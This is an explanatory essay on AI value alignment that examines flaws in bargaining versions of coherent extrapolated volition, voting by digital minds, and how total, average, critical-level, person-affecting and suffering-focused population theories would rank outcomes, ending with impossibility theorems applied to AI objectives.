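The version of CEV that Cederborg first criticised uses bargaining instead. Each person has a delegate who knows what that person would want after extrapolation, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. The procedure comes from work on combining moral theories, and Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out in detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Delegates can trade votes and propose compromises. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

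The false belief encourages compromise. In an ordinary vote, a party with 51% has no reason to listen to the rest. Delegates who expect a lottery think even a small party could win, so they all have a reason to look for a compromise that no one hates. Newberry and Ord note that holding many separate votes can still produce circular results, and that putting everything into a single vote makes the decision hopelessly complicated. Complexity matters less for a superintelligent AI, so Cederborg assumes a single vote on which AI to build next.

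*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows how a few fanatics could affect the outcome of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In its example, one person in a million, or 8,000 out of 8 billion, sincerely believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment.

1. The punishment would cost each heretic 10⁹ points. If the fanatics vote for it, the delegates think it has a one in a million chance of happening.
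2. Each heretic therefore has an expected loss of 10⁹/10⁶, or 1,000 points.
3. The heretics' delegates do better to accept any certain loss below 1,000 if the fanatics then stop voting for the worst punishment.
4. The fanatics agree, as long as they prefer a lesser punishment that is nearly certain to a tiny chance of the worst one.
5. Almost everyone votes for the lesser punishment, which wins the real count.

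People who would otherwise have lived at 80, as in H, would accept a life at −900, nine times as far below zero as the victims' lives in S. In an ordinary vote, the fanatics would have lost by 8 billion to 8,000.

In Cederborg's own, more extreme example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. Heretics would still accept this punishment if a clever enough AI could think of something far worse.

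Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. If 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the expected loss equals the value of heaven. The 1% can then claim the entire future. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV.

The rule also rewards milder forms of malice. In the discussion of his post, Cederborg describes a man called Steve, who wants everyone else punished but would settle for extra resources. The worse the punishment he wants, the more he gets for giving it up. Cederborg also compares two animal rights activists. Todd opposes all suffering, while Jeff wants to punish people who eat meat. They sound the same in a political debate, but one person like Jeff has more power in this parliament than a great many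 people like Todd.

*The case for more Alignment Target Analysis*, by Cederborg and Chi, suggests why the flaw went unnoticed for years. Moral theories seldom refer to each other, and hardly anyone believes a theory that demands the greatest possible harm to rival theories. The bargaining rule was therefore fairly safe in its original setting, but among billions of people, some will want to hurt others.

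#### Does the argument depend on extreme numbers?

One critic replied that the argument is a kind of Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets their way by threatening a huge but extremely unlikely loss. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person, the threat loses its force. Cederborg answers that one fanatic in a hundred, or even in a thousand, is not negligible, and that a powerful AI could find outcomes far worse than any human can imagine.

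The limit matters more than this reply suggests. If no life can be worse than −100, a person at 80 can lose at most 180 points. A one-in-a-million group can then extract less than 0.0002 points from each person, and a group of 1% can extract 1.8. This removes the catastrophe in the example but leaves the incentive, since people who want to do harm are still rewarded for not doing it. The designers would also be relying on a limit that nobody has measured.

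Another suggestion is that the AI should refuse to give in to threats. This rule may not apply to the fanatics, because they would vote for the punishment even if nobody offered them anything.

### Two proposed repairs

The first repair limits the delegates to changes that harm nobody compared with a world without the AI, which economists call Pareto improvements. Suppose everyone alive would have a welfare of 60 without the AI and cares only about their own welfare. H and M would be allowed, but Z and S would not, because everyone now alive dies in them.

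Such a rule could work even if some people are spiteful. For example, nine heretics and a fanatic might share 20 cakes. The fanatic gains a point for each cake she gets and loses a point for each cake a heretic gets. If she takes 11 and each heretic takes one, she gains 2 points overall and each heretic gains 1. The split is unfair, but everyone is better off and nobody is tortured.

Cederborg's counterexample involves only two people, Bob and Dave. Bob thinks that a powerful AI has a moral duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no AI than have an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic and objects to being punished. An AI that punishes Dave harms him, and one that doesn't is worse than no AI by Bob's standards, so every possible AI counts as harming at least one of them.

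Perhaps Bob would change his mind after learning more, or accept an AI that made some cakes and then dismantled itself. Cederborg replies that extrapolation would have to change everyone like Bob, and that an AI that leaves the future to others has still decided the world's fate. Neither side can show what extrapolated people would want. But a rule that gives each of 8 billion people a veto is fragile if one unusual moral view can block everything.

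Leaving out the people who would veto everything creates another problem. Among those who remain, the people closest to preferring no AI need the most persuading, so they get the largest concessions. The rule still fails less badly than the lottery, because the AI does nothing if no changes are permitted, although someone else may then build a worse one.

Cederborg suggests giving people influence over whether the AI counts wishes about them. The AI would ignore a wish about Steve unless the wish showed concern for his well-being or Steve approved of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would then carry no weight, and his delegate would have no reason to make concessions. Cederborg presents this as a direction for further designs and says that this influence is necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

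This approach addresses the underlying problem by treating a wish to hurt someone differently from a wish to be left alone. But it is hard to decide which preferences are about whom. If Steve has attacked Cara, her wish to have him locked up is about Steve, and he is unlikely to approve of counting it. The AI would need an exception for self-defence, and fanatics might claim that exception too. Almost any use of land or energy also affects somebody, so a broad definition of preferences about others would give everyone a veto again. If the fanatics want the AI to create new heretics and torment them, their wish is not clearly about anyone who now exists.

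Cederborg concludes more broadly that no one should want an AI that does "what a group wants" unless they want to hurt others, since each person's influence on it is negligible. The cases don't quite establish this, because most people accept collective decisions on many subjects as long as some things can't be decided that way. But the cases do show that an AI that combines people's wishes needs protections for individuals that don't depend on the result of the vote.

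### Those who have no vote

The 10¹⁵ minds that the AI torments on behalf of each heretic have no delegates, so they count in the negotiations only because a heretic cares about them.

Giving votes to digital minds creates the copying problem that Baum raised about standing, in a different form under each of the three rules. Under majority rule, one digital mind that doubles its numbers 33 times has 8.6 billion votes, enough to outvote every human. Under variance normalisation with 10¹² options, a single-minded digital mind needs only 14 doublings to do the same. In the parliament, the 8,000 fanatics could double their numbers ten times and make up about one in a thousand voters, which would raise the expected loss from 1,000 points each to about a million.

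Designers could give all copies of a person one vote to share. That seems right on the day of copying, when they all want the same things. But fifty years later, one of a billion copies may have a different job, friends and politics, and it would be hard to justify giving her only a billionth of a vote. The rule also wouldn't stop someone from gaining votes by building new minds that agree with him but aren't copies of him.

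Another option is to close the list of voters on a fixed date, as CEV does by consulting only the humans alive now. This stops people from creating new voters to sway the result, but it also excludes children born a day later and every digital mind the AI later creates. Counting everyone who would exist after the choice would let the AI choose its own voters, as Moret warned. In M, the digital minds would outvote the humans by a hundred to one.

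Delegates could represent those who can't vote. A cow has no opinion about H and M, so her delegate would have to vote for whatever was best for her. The AI would then be combining welfare again, and would need the zero point and common scale that combining wishes seemed to make unnecessary. The delegate's instructions are even less clear for a digital mind that will exist only if the AI picks M. That mind would have a life at 20 in M and no life in H, so its delegate would need to know whether creating someone with a good life benefits that person.

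## Ranking outcomes that contain different numbers of beings

To choose between H and M, an AI has to decide whether a trillion new lives at welfare level 20 are worth a loss of 10 points for every human. The rules for combining the welfare of a fixed group don't answer this. As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, someone who adds up welfare within a fixed group can still favour the total, the average or something in between when the number of beings varies.

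Philosophers have proposed several theories for ranking outcomes that contain different numbers of beings. All of them face serious objections, and there are proofs that no theory can meet every condition that seems reasonable. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of beings who ever live in an outcome and *a* is their average welfare.

### The total view

The total view scores an outcome as *n* × *a*, the number of beings times their average welfare. The main argument for it is that a good life is a good thing, so it is better to have more of them. The view is also easy to apply to one life at a time, because a new mind with a welfare of 20 adds 20 to the score, and the AI doesn't need to know how many other beings there are or how well they live.

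The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that some huge population of lives barely worth living is better than a large population of excellent lives. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2022) gives a small example. Ten people with decent lives at welfare level 10 have a total of 100, so the total view ranks them below 101 people who barely survive at level 1. Parfit's original version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), starts with at least ten billion people who all live very well. H is a population of that size, and the total view ranks Z, the huge population of lives barely worth living, above it.

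Some philosophers reply that we shouldn't trust our reaction to cases like Z. Nobody can picture a million billion lives, and people may imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one, although by definition it is slightly good for whoever lives it.

Parfit also found an argument that leads to the conclusion without assuming the total view. Adding 10 billion people at 20 to the 10 billion in H, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. Bringing all 20 billion to 55 then raises both the total and the average and makes everyone equal, so it seems better. Together, these steps imply that 20 billion people at 55 are better than 10 billion at 80, and repeating them eventually leads to lives like those in Z. Anyone who rejects the result has to reject one of the steps. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, stress that the problem arises for every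 moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not just for utilitarians.

These replies make it easier to accept that Z is better than H in the abstract, but they give less support to the claim that an AI should be free to bring Z about. An AI that maximised total welfare would create whichever minds produce the most welfare from the available energy. It would work hard to prevent the end of all good lives, but it would preserve humans only as long as no other use of their resources would produce more welfare.

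### The average view

The average view scores an outcome by its average wellbeing, *a*. This fits the idea that a bigger population isn't better for anyone in it. Also, someone who was equally likely to be any member of a population would expect to do best in the one with the highest average. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion too, since no number of lives at wellbeing 1 ranks above a population of lives at 80.

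The average view leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. In Sakamoto's example, a society has ten people at 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. A defender can say that the name is unfair, because the view treats both additions as bad and only ranks one as worse. But the view can also treat adding bad lives as an improvement. If everyone is already in agony at −100, creating a million more people at −99 counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

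If the average covers everyone who ever lives, it also depends on the dead, whom nobody can affect. Suppose 100 billion people lived before the AI made its choice. If their average welfare was 20, H has an average of about 25 and M about 20, so H is better. If their average welfare was 10, H has an average of about 16 and M about 19.5, so M is better. The AI would therefore need to know how well people lived in the past to decide whether to create digital minds.

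If the AI kept recalculating the average and left out the dead, it could raise the average by killing anyone below it. Even without that mistake, an AI with this objective would try to prevent every life below the average, however good. Of the four outcomes, it would pick S, where the average is 89.8 despite the 10 billion victims, and it would rank a single mind at 95 even higher.

### Variable-value views

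Greaves notes that an additional happy person seems to matter more when only ten others will ever live than when there are already 100 billion. Variable-value views reflect this by scoring an outcome as *a* × *g*(*n*), where *a* is average welfare and *g* rises with the number of beings, *n*, but levels off towards a ceiling. They approximate the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large.

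The designers have to decide what counts as large. One suitable formula is *g*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + *k*), which reaches half its ceiling when there are *k* beings. If *k* is 10 billion, H scores 40 and Z scores 1. If *k* is a trillion, H scores only 0.79 and Z still scores almost 1, so Z ranks higher. The view still technically avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because 13 billion humans at 80 would rank above any number of lives at 1, but that doesn't help if there are only 10 billion humans.

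These views also imply the Sadistic Conclusion, because they come so close to the average view when populations are large. Theodore Sider showed that a diminishing-value theory can avoid both Conclusions. His theory ranks happy people from best off to worst off and gives each person's welfare less weight than the last. Suppose the first weight is 1 and each later weight is two thirds of the one before. If Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20, they score 100 + 13.3 = 113.3. If they shared the same total equally, at 60 each, they would score only 60 + 40 = 100. Even at 65 each, they would score only 108.3. The theory therefore treats equality as bad, and Sider offered it only to show that avoiding both Conclusions is possible.

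An AI with a variable-value objective would first focus on increasing the population, then on raising average welfare. When it should switch depends on how many beings exist elsewhere. If distant galaxies are already full of life, another trillion minds on Earth would add almost nothing to *g*, and the AI should follow the average view from the start.

### Critical levels

Critical-level views score an outcome as *n* × (*a* − *c*), where *c* is the welfare a new life must exceed to improve the outcome. They keep the total view's main advantage, because the value of a new life still doesn't depend on anyone else. With a critical level of 5, every mind in Z makes the outcome 4 points worse, so Z's score drops from 10¹⁵ to −4 × 10¹⁵.

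A critical level changes the scores in the same way as moving the zero point, so the ranking of Z is again extremely sensitive to where that level is set.

| Critical level | Score of Z | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | Z, S, M, H |
| 0.2 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | S, Z, M, H |
| 0.99 | 10¹³ | S, M, Z, H |
| 1 | 0 | S, M, H, Z |
| 20 | −1.9 × 10¹⁶ | S, H, M, Z |

Changing the critical level by less than one point moves Z from first place to last, and philosophers who accept a critical level don't agree on where it is.

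If the critical level *c* is low, a close relative of the Repugnant Conclusion returns. With *c* at 5, a trillion lives at 6 score 10¹² and beat H. Raising the level makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse. With *c* at 5, adding one mind at −100 lowers the total by 105 points, which is better than adding 27 minds at 1, which lowers it by 108. With *c* at 50, adding one mind at −100 is better than adding just four people like Ben, whose life at 10 is lonely but still worth living. Greaves describes this as a dilemma for anyone who defends a critical level. If *c* is set at a fairly good life, it no longer seems repugnant for huge numbers of slightly better lives to win, but the Sadistic Conclusion becomes severe.

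An AI whose objective included a critical level would prevent lives that are good for those who live them. It would also favour a few long lives over many short ones, because the formula subtracts *c* once per life. If *c* is 5 and welfare adds up over a lifetime, one mind with a lifetime score of 200 counts for 195, while ten minds with 20 each count for 150. The AI would therefore need to know whether a program that is paused, copied or merged with another is one life or several.

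### Critical ranges

Critical-range views replace the single level with a range, say from 0 to 5. One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. S is then better than M, and M is better than H. Z can't be compared with any of them, because it scores highest at 0 and lowest at 5.

This avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, and it reflects how unsure people are about lives that are only just good. But it doesn't support the common belief that H is better than Z, and it leaves an AI without instructions for choosing between them.

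Suppose the AI may switch to any plan that isn't worse than its current one. It starts with H and may switch to a plan with the humans at 70 and a trillion new minds at 3, because the two plans aren't comparable. It may then switch to a plan with the humans at 79 and no new minds, because that plan isn't comparable with the second one either. All the humans are now a point worse off than in H, and nobody has benefited. A rule against adopting any plan worse than one the AI has already given up would prevent this, but the designers would have to add it.

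### Person-affecting views

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". Person-affecting views develop this idea. Their best argument is that if an AI doesn't create a happy mind, nobody is worse off, because a mind that never exists can't miss anything. But a new life could contain all the joy, knowledge and love that make existing lives valuable. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, thinks that these intuitions cancel out, so we have to judge the views by what they imply.

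Being neutral about adding a person can't mean that an outcome with the extra person is exactly as good as one without. An AI could add the same person at a welfare level of 5 or 100. If both outcomes were exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be exactly as good as each other, but the outcome at 100 is plainly better.

A simple alternative is to add up the welfare of only the people who exist when the AI chooses. As we saw, this ranks H first. An AI with this objective would keep the humans alive and serve them as well as it could.

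An AI that followed this view would also have no concern for anyone it created. Greaves illustrates this with two possible future populations, one in bliss and the other in hell. If none of these people has been born yet, the view treats the two futures as equally good. The AI would therefore create a trillion minds in agony if this made one living human slightly happier, and it would ignore the welfare of children born next year.

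Counting only those who turn out to exist doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could then justify almost any population with good lives by creating it. Suppose the AI can create one group with wonderful lives or another with mediocre lives. If it creates the second group, only its members count, and the view implies that the AI chose the better outcome.

#### The asymmetry

Most people who like Narveson's slogan don't want to be neutral about creating miserable lives. The asymmetry holds that it is bad to create someone with a bad life but neutral to create someone with a good one. Adding this to the simple view lowers S's score to −10¹², because of the 10 billion victims at −100 each, and leaves the other scores unchanged.

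The AI would then have a reason not to create minds in agony, but no reason to create happy minds to make up for the occasional failure. It would choose an empty universe over one with ten trillion minds at welfare 90 and a single mind at −1. Some philosophers think the asymmetry favours human extinction, since some future people are almost certain to have terrible lives. Others dispute this, and one possible reply is that good lives can offset bad ones without being a reason to create anyone.

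### The non-identity problem

Parfit's non-identity problem is about choices that change who will exist. In Thornley's version, we must create either Amy, with a life at welfare level 1, or Bobby, with a life at welfare level 100. Creating Bobby seems clearly better. But if existing can't be better for a person than never existing, then creating Bobby isn't better for him or for anyone else. A view on which an outcome can be better only by being better for someone therefore implies that creating Amy is just as good.

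Large decisions nearly always change who will exist. A new transport policy changes when couples meet and conceive, so after a few generations entirely different people exist. An AI that designs digital minds decides who exists every time it chooses a design. If the view can't distinguish Amy from Bobby, the AI has no reason to make its new minds happy rather than barely content.

Narrow person-affecting views accept that we may create Amy. Thornley makes trouble for them by adding a third option:

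1. Amy at 1.
2. Bobby at 100.
3. Amy and Bobby, both at 10.

If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may choose it even though the third option is better for Amy, gives Bobby a good life and is perfectly equal. If the third option is permissible, we may take 90 points from Bobby to create another person with a mediocre life, which even the total view would forbid here. The only other possibility is that we must create Bobby alone, in which case adding an option that is itself wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to a diner who picks apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and says, "In that case, I'll have the blueberry." Someone could steer an AI that chose this way by offering it options it would never take.

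Wide views require us to create Bobby rather than Amy, but they run into difficulty when the choice has two stages. Suppose we first choose whether to create Amy, and later choose whether to create Bobby. Each creation is optional when taken alone, so it seems that we may create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. Yet wide views forbid this outcome when we choose it in a single step. Thornley's online summary, *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, objects that what we must do would then depend on facts such as whether we pull one lever or two. If we must instead create Bobby because we created Amy, a choice made many years ago can create a duty now.

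Some philosophers, including David Boonin, accept the narrow verdict about Amy and Bobby. But Risberg argues in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's reasoning would also permit creating someone whose life is not worth living instead of someone with a very good life.

#### Minimising harm

A more elaborate approach is to minimise total harm, where a person's harm in an outcome is how much worse off they are than in the available outcome that is best for them. People who never exist suffer no harm. The humans suffer no harm in H, lose 10 points each in M (10¹¹ in total) and lose 80 each in Z (8 × 10¹¹ in total). S is worst because its victims would have been better off not existing. The ranking from best to worst is H, M, Z, S, which many people would find sensible.

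If the AI gains a fifth option, with the same digital minds as in M at 21 instead of 20 and the humans at 60, each digital mind in M is now one point below its best. This adds 10¹² of harm to M, so M now ranks below Z, although neither outcome has changed.

The view also makes it hard to justify creating more than one mind. Suppose an AI can create twins, either with Amy's welfare at 99 and Bobby's at 100 or the other way round. Whichever it chooses, one twin could have been a point better off, so on this view creating nobody does the least harm. An AI that divides computing power among new minds would face this problem constantly, because it could always have given some mind a little more.

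Meacham's version, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, solves the non-identity problem by matching people in one outcome with counterparts in another, so Amy's life at 1 counts as falling short of Bobby's at 100. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it still faces the problem of the twins.

Copying makes all person-affecting views harder to apply. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses cases in which people split in two to argue that these views either face the same problems as their rivals or stop being very person-affecting. Suppose a person becomes a digital mind and the AI makes a trillion copies. If all the copies count as the original person, the AI can favour enormous populations for the sake of one existing person. If they all count as new people, splitting seems as bad for the original as dying, even though every copy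 remembers being that person and carries on their plans.

### Giving suffering priority

The simplest suffering-focused view ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain, and the least is best. If misery means lives below zero, S has 10¹² points of it and the other three outcomes have none, so they tie. Clark Wolf's version uses other principles to break such ties and might therefore prefer H, but no amount of happiness can outweigh a difference in misery.

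Knutsson (2024) thinks that Wolf and a few others largely solved population ethics decades ago. The best argument for their view is that it is wrong to make some beings happy through the misery of others. The ten trillion happy minds in S would have lost nothing if they had never existed, while its victims live in torment. Christoph Fehige compares a life to a barrel of water. A full barrel can't be made any fuller, and removing a glass of water makes it a little less full. Similarly, a life with every desire satisfied is only neutral, and each frustrated desire makes it slightly worse.

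On this view, nothing can be better than an empty world. Most philosophers take that as a decisive objection, but Knutsson thinks the claim is correct and says that positive welfare doesn't exist. He adds that people who reject the view usually rely on the opposite intuition rather than on an argument. That is fair, but his view also depends on intuitions, and anyone who is sure that some moments are good in themselves has a reason to reject it.

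The ranking depends heavily on what counts as misery. If the view counts every pain, including pains in good lives, the tie disappears. If each mind in Z has 11 units of pain and 12 of pleasure, Z contains 1.1 × 10¹⁶ units of pain and may be far worse than S. H contains some pain too, so the AI would again do best by emptying the world. If it could act only by preventing births, it would prevent them all. Designers who held this axiology could forbid the AI to kill, but the rule would have to hold even though the AI's objective would always favour breaking it.

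On a milder view, suffering counts for more than happiness, but not infinitely more. S would then be worse than an empty world only if each point of suffering counted for more than about 900 points of happiness.

### The four outcomes side by side

The table gives the scores under each theory. The variable-value rows use the formula with *k*.

| Theory | H | M | Z | S | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
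| Total | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2.07 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 8.99 × 10¹⁴ | Z, S, M, H |
| Average | 80 | 20.5 | 1 | 89.8 | S, H, M, Z |
| Variable value, *k* = 10¹⁰ | 40 | 20.3 | 1.0 | 89.7 | S, H, M, Z |
| Variable value, *k* = 10¹² | 0.79 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 81.7 | S, M, Z, H |
| Critical level 5 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.57 × 10¹³ | −4 × 10¹⁵ | 8.49 × 10¹⁴ | S, M, H, Z |
| Critical range 0 to 5 | 7.5 to 8 × 10¹¹ | 1.57 to 2.07 × 10¹³ | −4 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ | 8.49 to 8.99 × 10¹⁴ | S, M, H; Z not comparable |
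| Existing people only | 8 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 0 | H, M, then Z and S tied |
| Existing people, with the asymmetry | 8 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 0 | −10¹² | H, M, Z, S |
| Least suffering | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10¹² | H, M and Z tied, then S |

The theories that differ most about population size often agree in ranking S first, even though it kills every human and contains 10 billion minds in torment. None of them ranks M first outright, although it keeps the humans alive with good lives and adds a trillion more. An AI that maximises a single score has no reason to choose an outcome because it does fairly well on several scores.

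### What ordinary people think

Designers who can't choose between these theories might look at what most people believe. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, almost all in the United States.

In three of the experiments, participants were asked what percentage of people in a world would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was about 76%. This might only show that people think torture is more intense than love. Caviola and colleagues therefore told another group that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equally intense, and the average fell to 62%. The most common answer was 51%, which gives suffering no extra weight. S is well above all of these thresholds,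 since 99.9% of its minds are happy.

To test Narveson's slogan, participants in two experiments rated whether adding one person would make a world better or worse, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). In a world of a million people with neutral lives, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Participants were therefore not neutral about adding a happy person, which they thought was about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. The effects were larger in an empty world than in a world of 10 billion people, as variable-value views predict. Similarly, in an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, only 15% of respondents thought that a future child's suffering was relevant to a couple's decision to have the child but that the child's happiness was not.

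The results were different when participants chose between whole civilisations. In one experiment, 789 people compared two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other. Everybody in both was equally happy, or everybody in both was equally unhappy. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger one), with 4 meaning no preference.

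| Sizes compared | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants stopped wanting more happy people between the last two sizes, but objected to more unhappy people at every size. The instructions had ruled out overcrowding and shortages, though some comments suggest that participants worried about them anyway. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses such results to argue that the public's views support a focus on preventing futures with huge numbers of miserable beings.

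People also cared about the average. They were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 people at 70, but preferred the 1,000 to even a billion people at 50. This suggests they would choose H over Z. In the last experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a civilisation that contained the same people and another 1,000 at −90. On average they preferred the larger civilisation, even though the added people were close to the worst suffering imaginable. But when asked in general terms, they said it is bad to add unhappy people who are less unhappy than the average.

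In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025), two reviewers thought the study by Caviola and colleagues valuable but raised doubts about how to interpret it. Reinstein summarises their comments in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*. One reviewer suspected that participants gave extra weight to suffering because they were asked what would make a world "overall positive", and suggested also asking what would make it overall negative. The other noted that fewer than half of the participants in one experiment could tell that two civilisations had the same total happiness. Caviola and colleagues found the same pattern among those who got the sums right, so poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. A more lasting problem is that the averages hide disagreement. In the experiment with equal intensities, 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so the average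 may describe very few people's views.

In the online discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers advised against simply adopting the public's first reactions. More thought might improve them, and participants whom Caviola and colleagues told to think hard gave somewhat more weight to total welfare. But the instruction did not significantly change their answers about adding people with negative welfare. In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) asked 543 people to resolve conflicts between their general principles and their judgments about particular populations. Participants were more likely to give up the principle than the judgment. An AI that worked out what people would think after reflection might therefore find that many would still prefer adding tormented people and would drop the principle against it.

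## What the impossibility theorems leave a designer to choose

Every theory in the last section's table has consequences that many people find hard to accept. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that apply to these theories and to any found in the future. Each theorem starts from a short list of conditions that seem reasonable for ranking populations, and shows that no ranking can meet them all. A designer therefore has to give up or weaken at least one condition.

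### Four conditions that conflict

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, takes the simplest of these theorems from Arrhenius and applies it to AI. It has four conditions:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
- Dominance Addition: if everyone in a population gains and new people with lives worth living join them, the outcome is not worse.
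- Inequality Aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of badly off people for whom equality would be worth the cost. Bringing both groups to one level, anywhere between their present levels, would then be at least as good as leaving them unequal.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

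Quality rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof below follows Thomas's short version in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Suppose the excellent population that Quality guarantees is H, which has 10 billion humans at welfare level 80.

1. Give each human in H one more point and add 990 billion minds at 1. Call this outcome A. By Dominance Addition, A is not worse than H.
2. Bring everyone in A to 2, which gives outcome B, a trillion beings at 2. The humans lose 79 points each and the others gain one each, so total welfare rises from 1.8 trillion to 2 trillion. By Inequality Aversion, B is at least as good as A.
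3. Raise everyone in B to 3, which gives outcome C. By Egalitarian Dominance, C is better than B, so it is also better than A.
4. By Quality, H is at least as good as C. H is therefore better than A, which contradicts step 1.

The contradiction doesn't depend on these numbers. Inequality Aversion requires only that some number of badly off people be large enough, so anyone who thinks 990 billion is too few can use a quadrillion. If H isn't a population whose existence Quality guarantees, the proof can start from one that is.

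### A theorem without Dominance Addition

Several philosophers reject Dominance Addition, and the average view and critical-level views both violate it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, therefore proves a theorem that does without it. Stated informally, no complete ranking can do all of the following:

1. Rank one population above another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.
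2. Treat adding a group of people as at least as bad as adding a smaller, better-off group, whenever everyone added is worse off than the original people and adding the smaller group is bad.
3. Accept that, for some number *n*, adding *n* people with splendid lives and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with lives barely worth living.
4. Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.
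5. Avoid the Sadistic Conclusion.
6. Never rank a perfectly equal population below an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The total view fails the fourth requirement, the average and critical-level views fail the fifth, and Sider's theory fails the sixth. A rule that ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person fails the third, because one life with welfare slightly below zero would outweigh any number of excellent lives.

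### Learning the ranking from people

Eckersley argues that letting an AI learn the ranking from human feedback doesn't spare a developer the choice if the AI ends up with a complete ranking, since the theorems apply to every complete ranking, wherever it came from. People's answers to a series of comparisons can also conflict in the same way as the theorems' conditions.

Suppose raters see the four pairs from the proof equally often, and 90% of them answer each pair as its condition requires, preferring A to H, B to A, C to B and H to C. Each outcome wins one of its pairings and loses the other by the same margin, so standard preference training gives all four the same score. The AI is then indifferent between a trillion people at 2 and a trillion at 3, although 90% of raters preferred one to the other.

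If the developers showed raters one of the pairs less often than the others, the best-fitting scores would go against the majority on that pair. The sampling schedule would then determine which condition the scores violate, without anyone having thought about it.

Eckersley also doubts that a compromise between theories would work. Suppose an AI's score is total welfare plus 10 billion times average welfare. In H the two parts are equal, at 8 × 10¹¹ each. In Z the total contributes 10¹⁵ and the average only 10¹⁰, so the average has almost no effect on the score and the AI prefers Z. Weights that seem to balance the two theories for today's population can stop doing so once the AI can create a much larger one.

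### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions should have an objective that is sometimes uncertain. One way to do this is with a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, meaning that neither outcome is better and the two aren't equally good.

A designer who leaves comparisons undecided must leave at least two of the four undecided, because any three settle the fourth. Suppose the designer leaves only H and C undecided and accepts steps 1 to 3, so that A is at least as good as H, B is at least as good as A, and C is better than B. By transitivity, C is then better than H, which violates Quality.

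Eckersley's general proof needs a small correction. He writes every step of the circle as "at least as good as", but such a circle is consistent if all the outcomes are equally good. A contradiction requires at least one step to be a strict improvement. Egalitarian Dominance provides one here, so the result holds for this theorem.

The critical-range view from the last section shows that two gaps can be enough. With a range from 0 to 5, the scores in trillions are:

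| Outcome | Score at critical level 0 | Score at critical level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| A | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| B | 2 | −3 |
| C | 3 | −2 |

B is better than A, and C is better than B, throughout the range. H is worse than both A and C at one end of the range and better than both at the other, so the range doesn't determine how H compares with either.

A gap in the ranking satisfies some conditions but not others, though. Dominance Addition requires only that A is not worse than H, which is true if they can't be compared. Quality requires H to be at least as good as C, so a gap between them violates it and only replaces a wrong verdict about excellent lives with no verdict. The proof above never assumed a complete ranking, so no partial ordering meets all four conditions as stated.

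Arrhenius concedes that his six-condition theorem needs a complete ranking. But he had already proved a five-condition theorem that allows gaps in the ranking, in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999). He also wants a welfare-based reason why two populations shouldn't be comparable.

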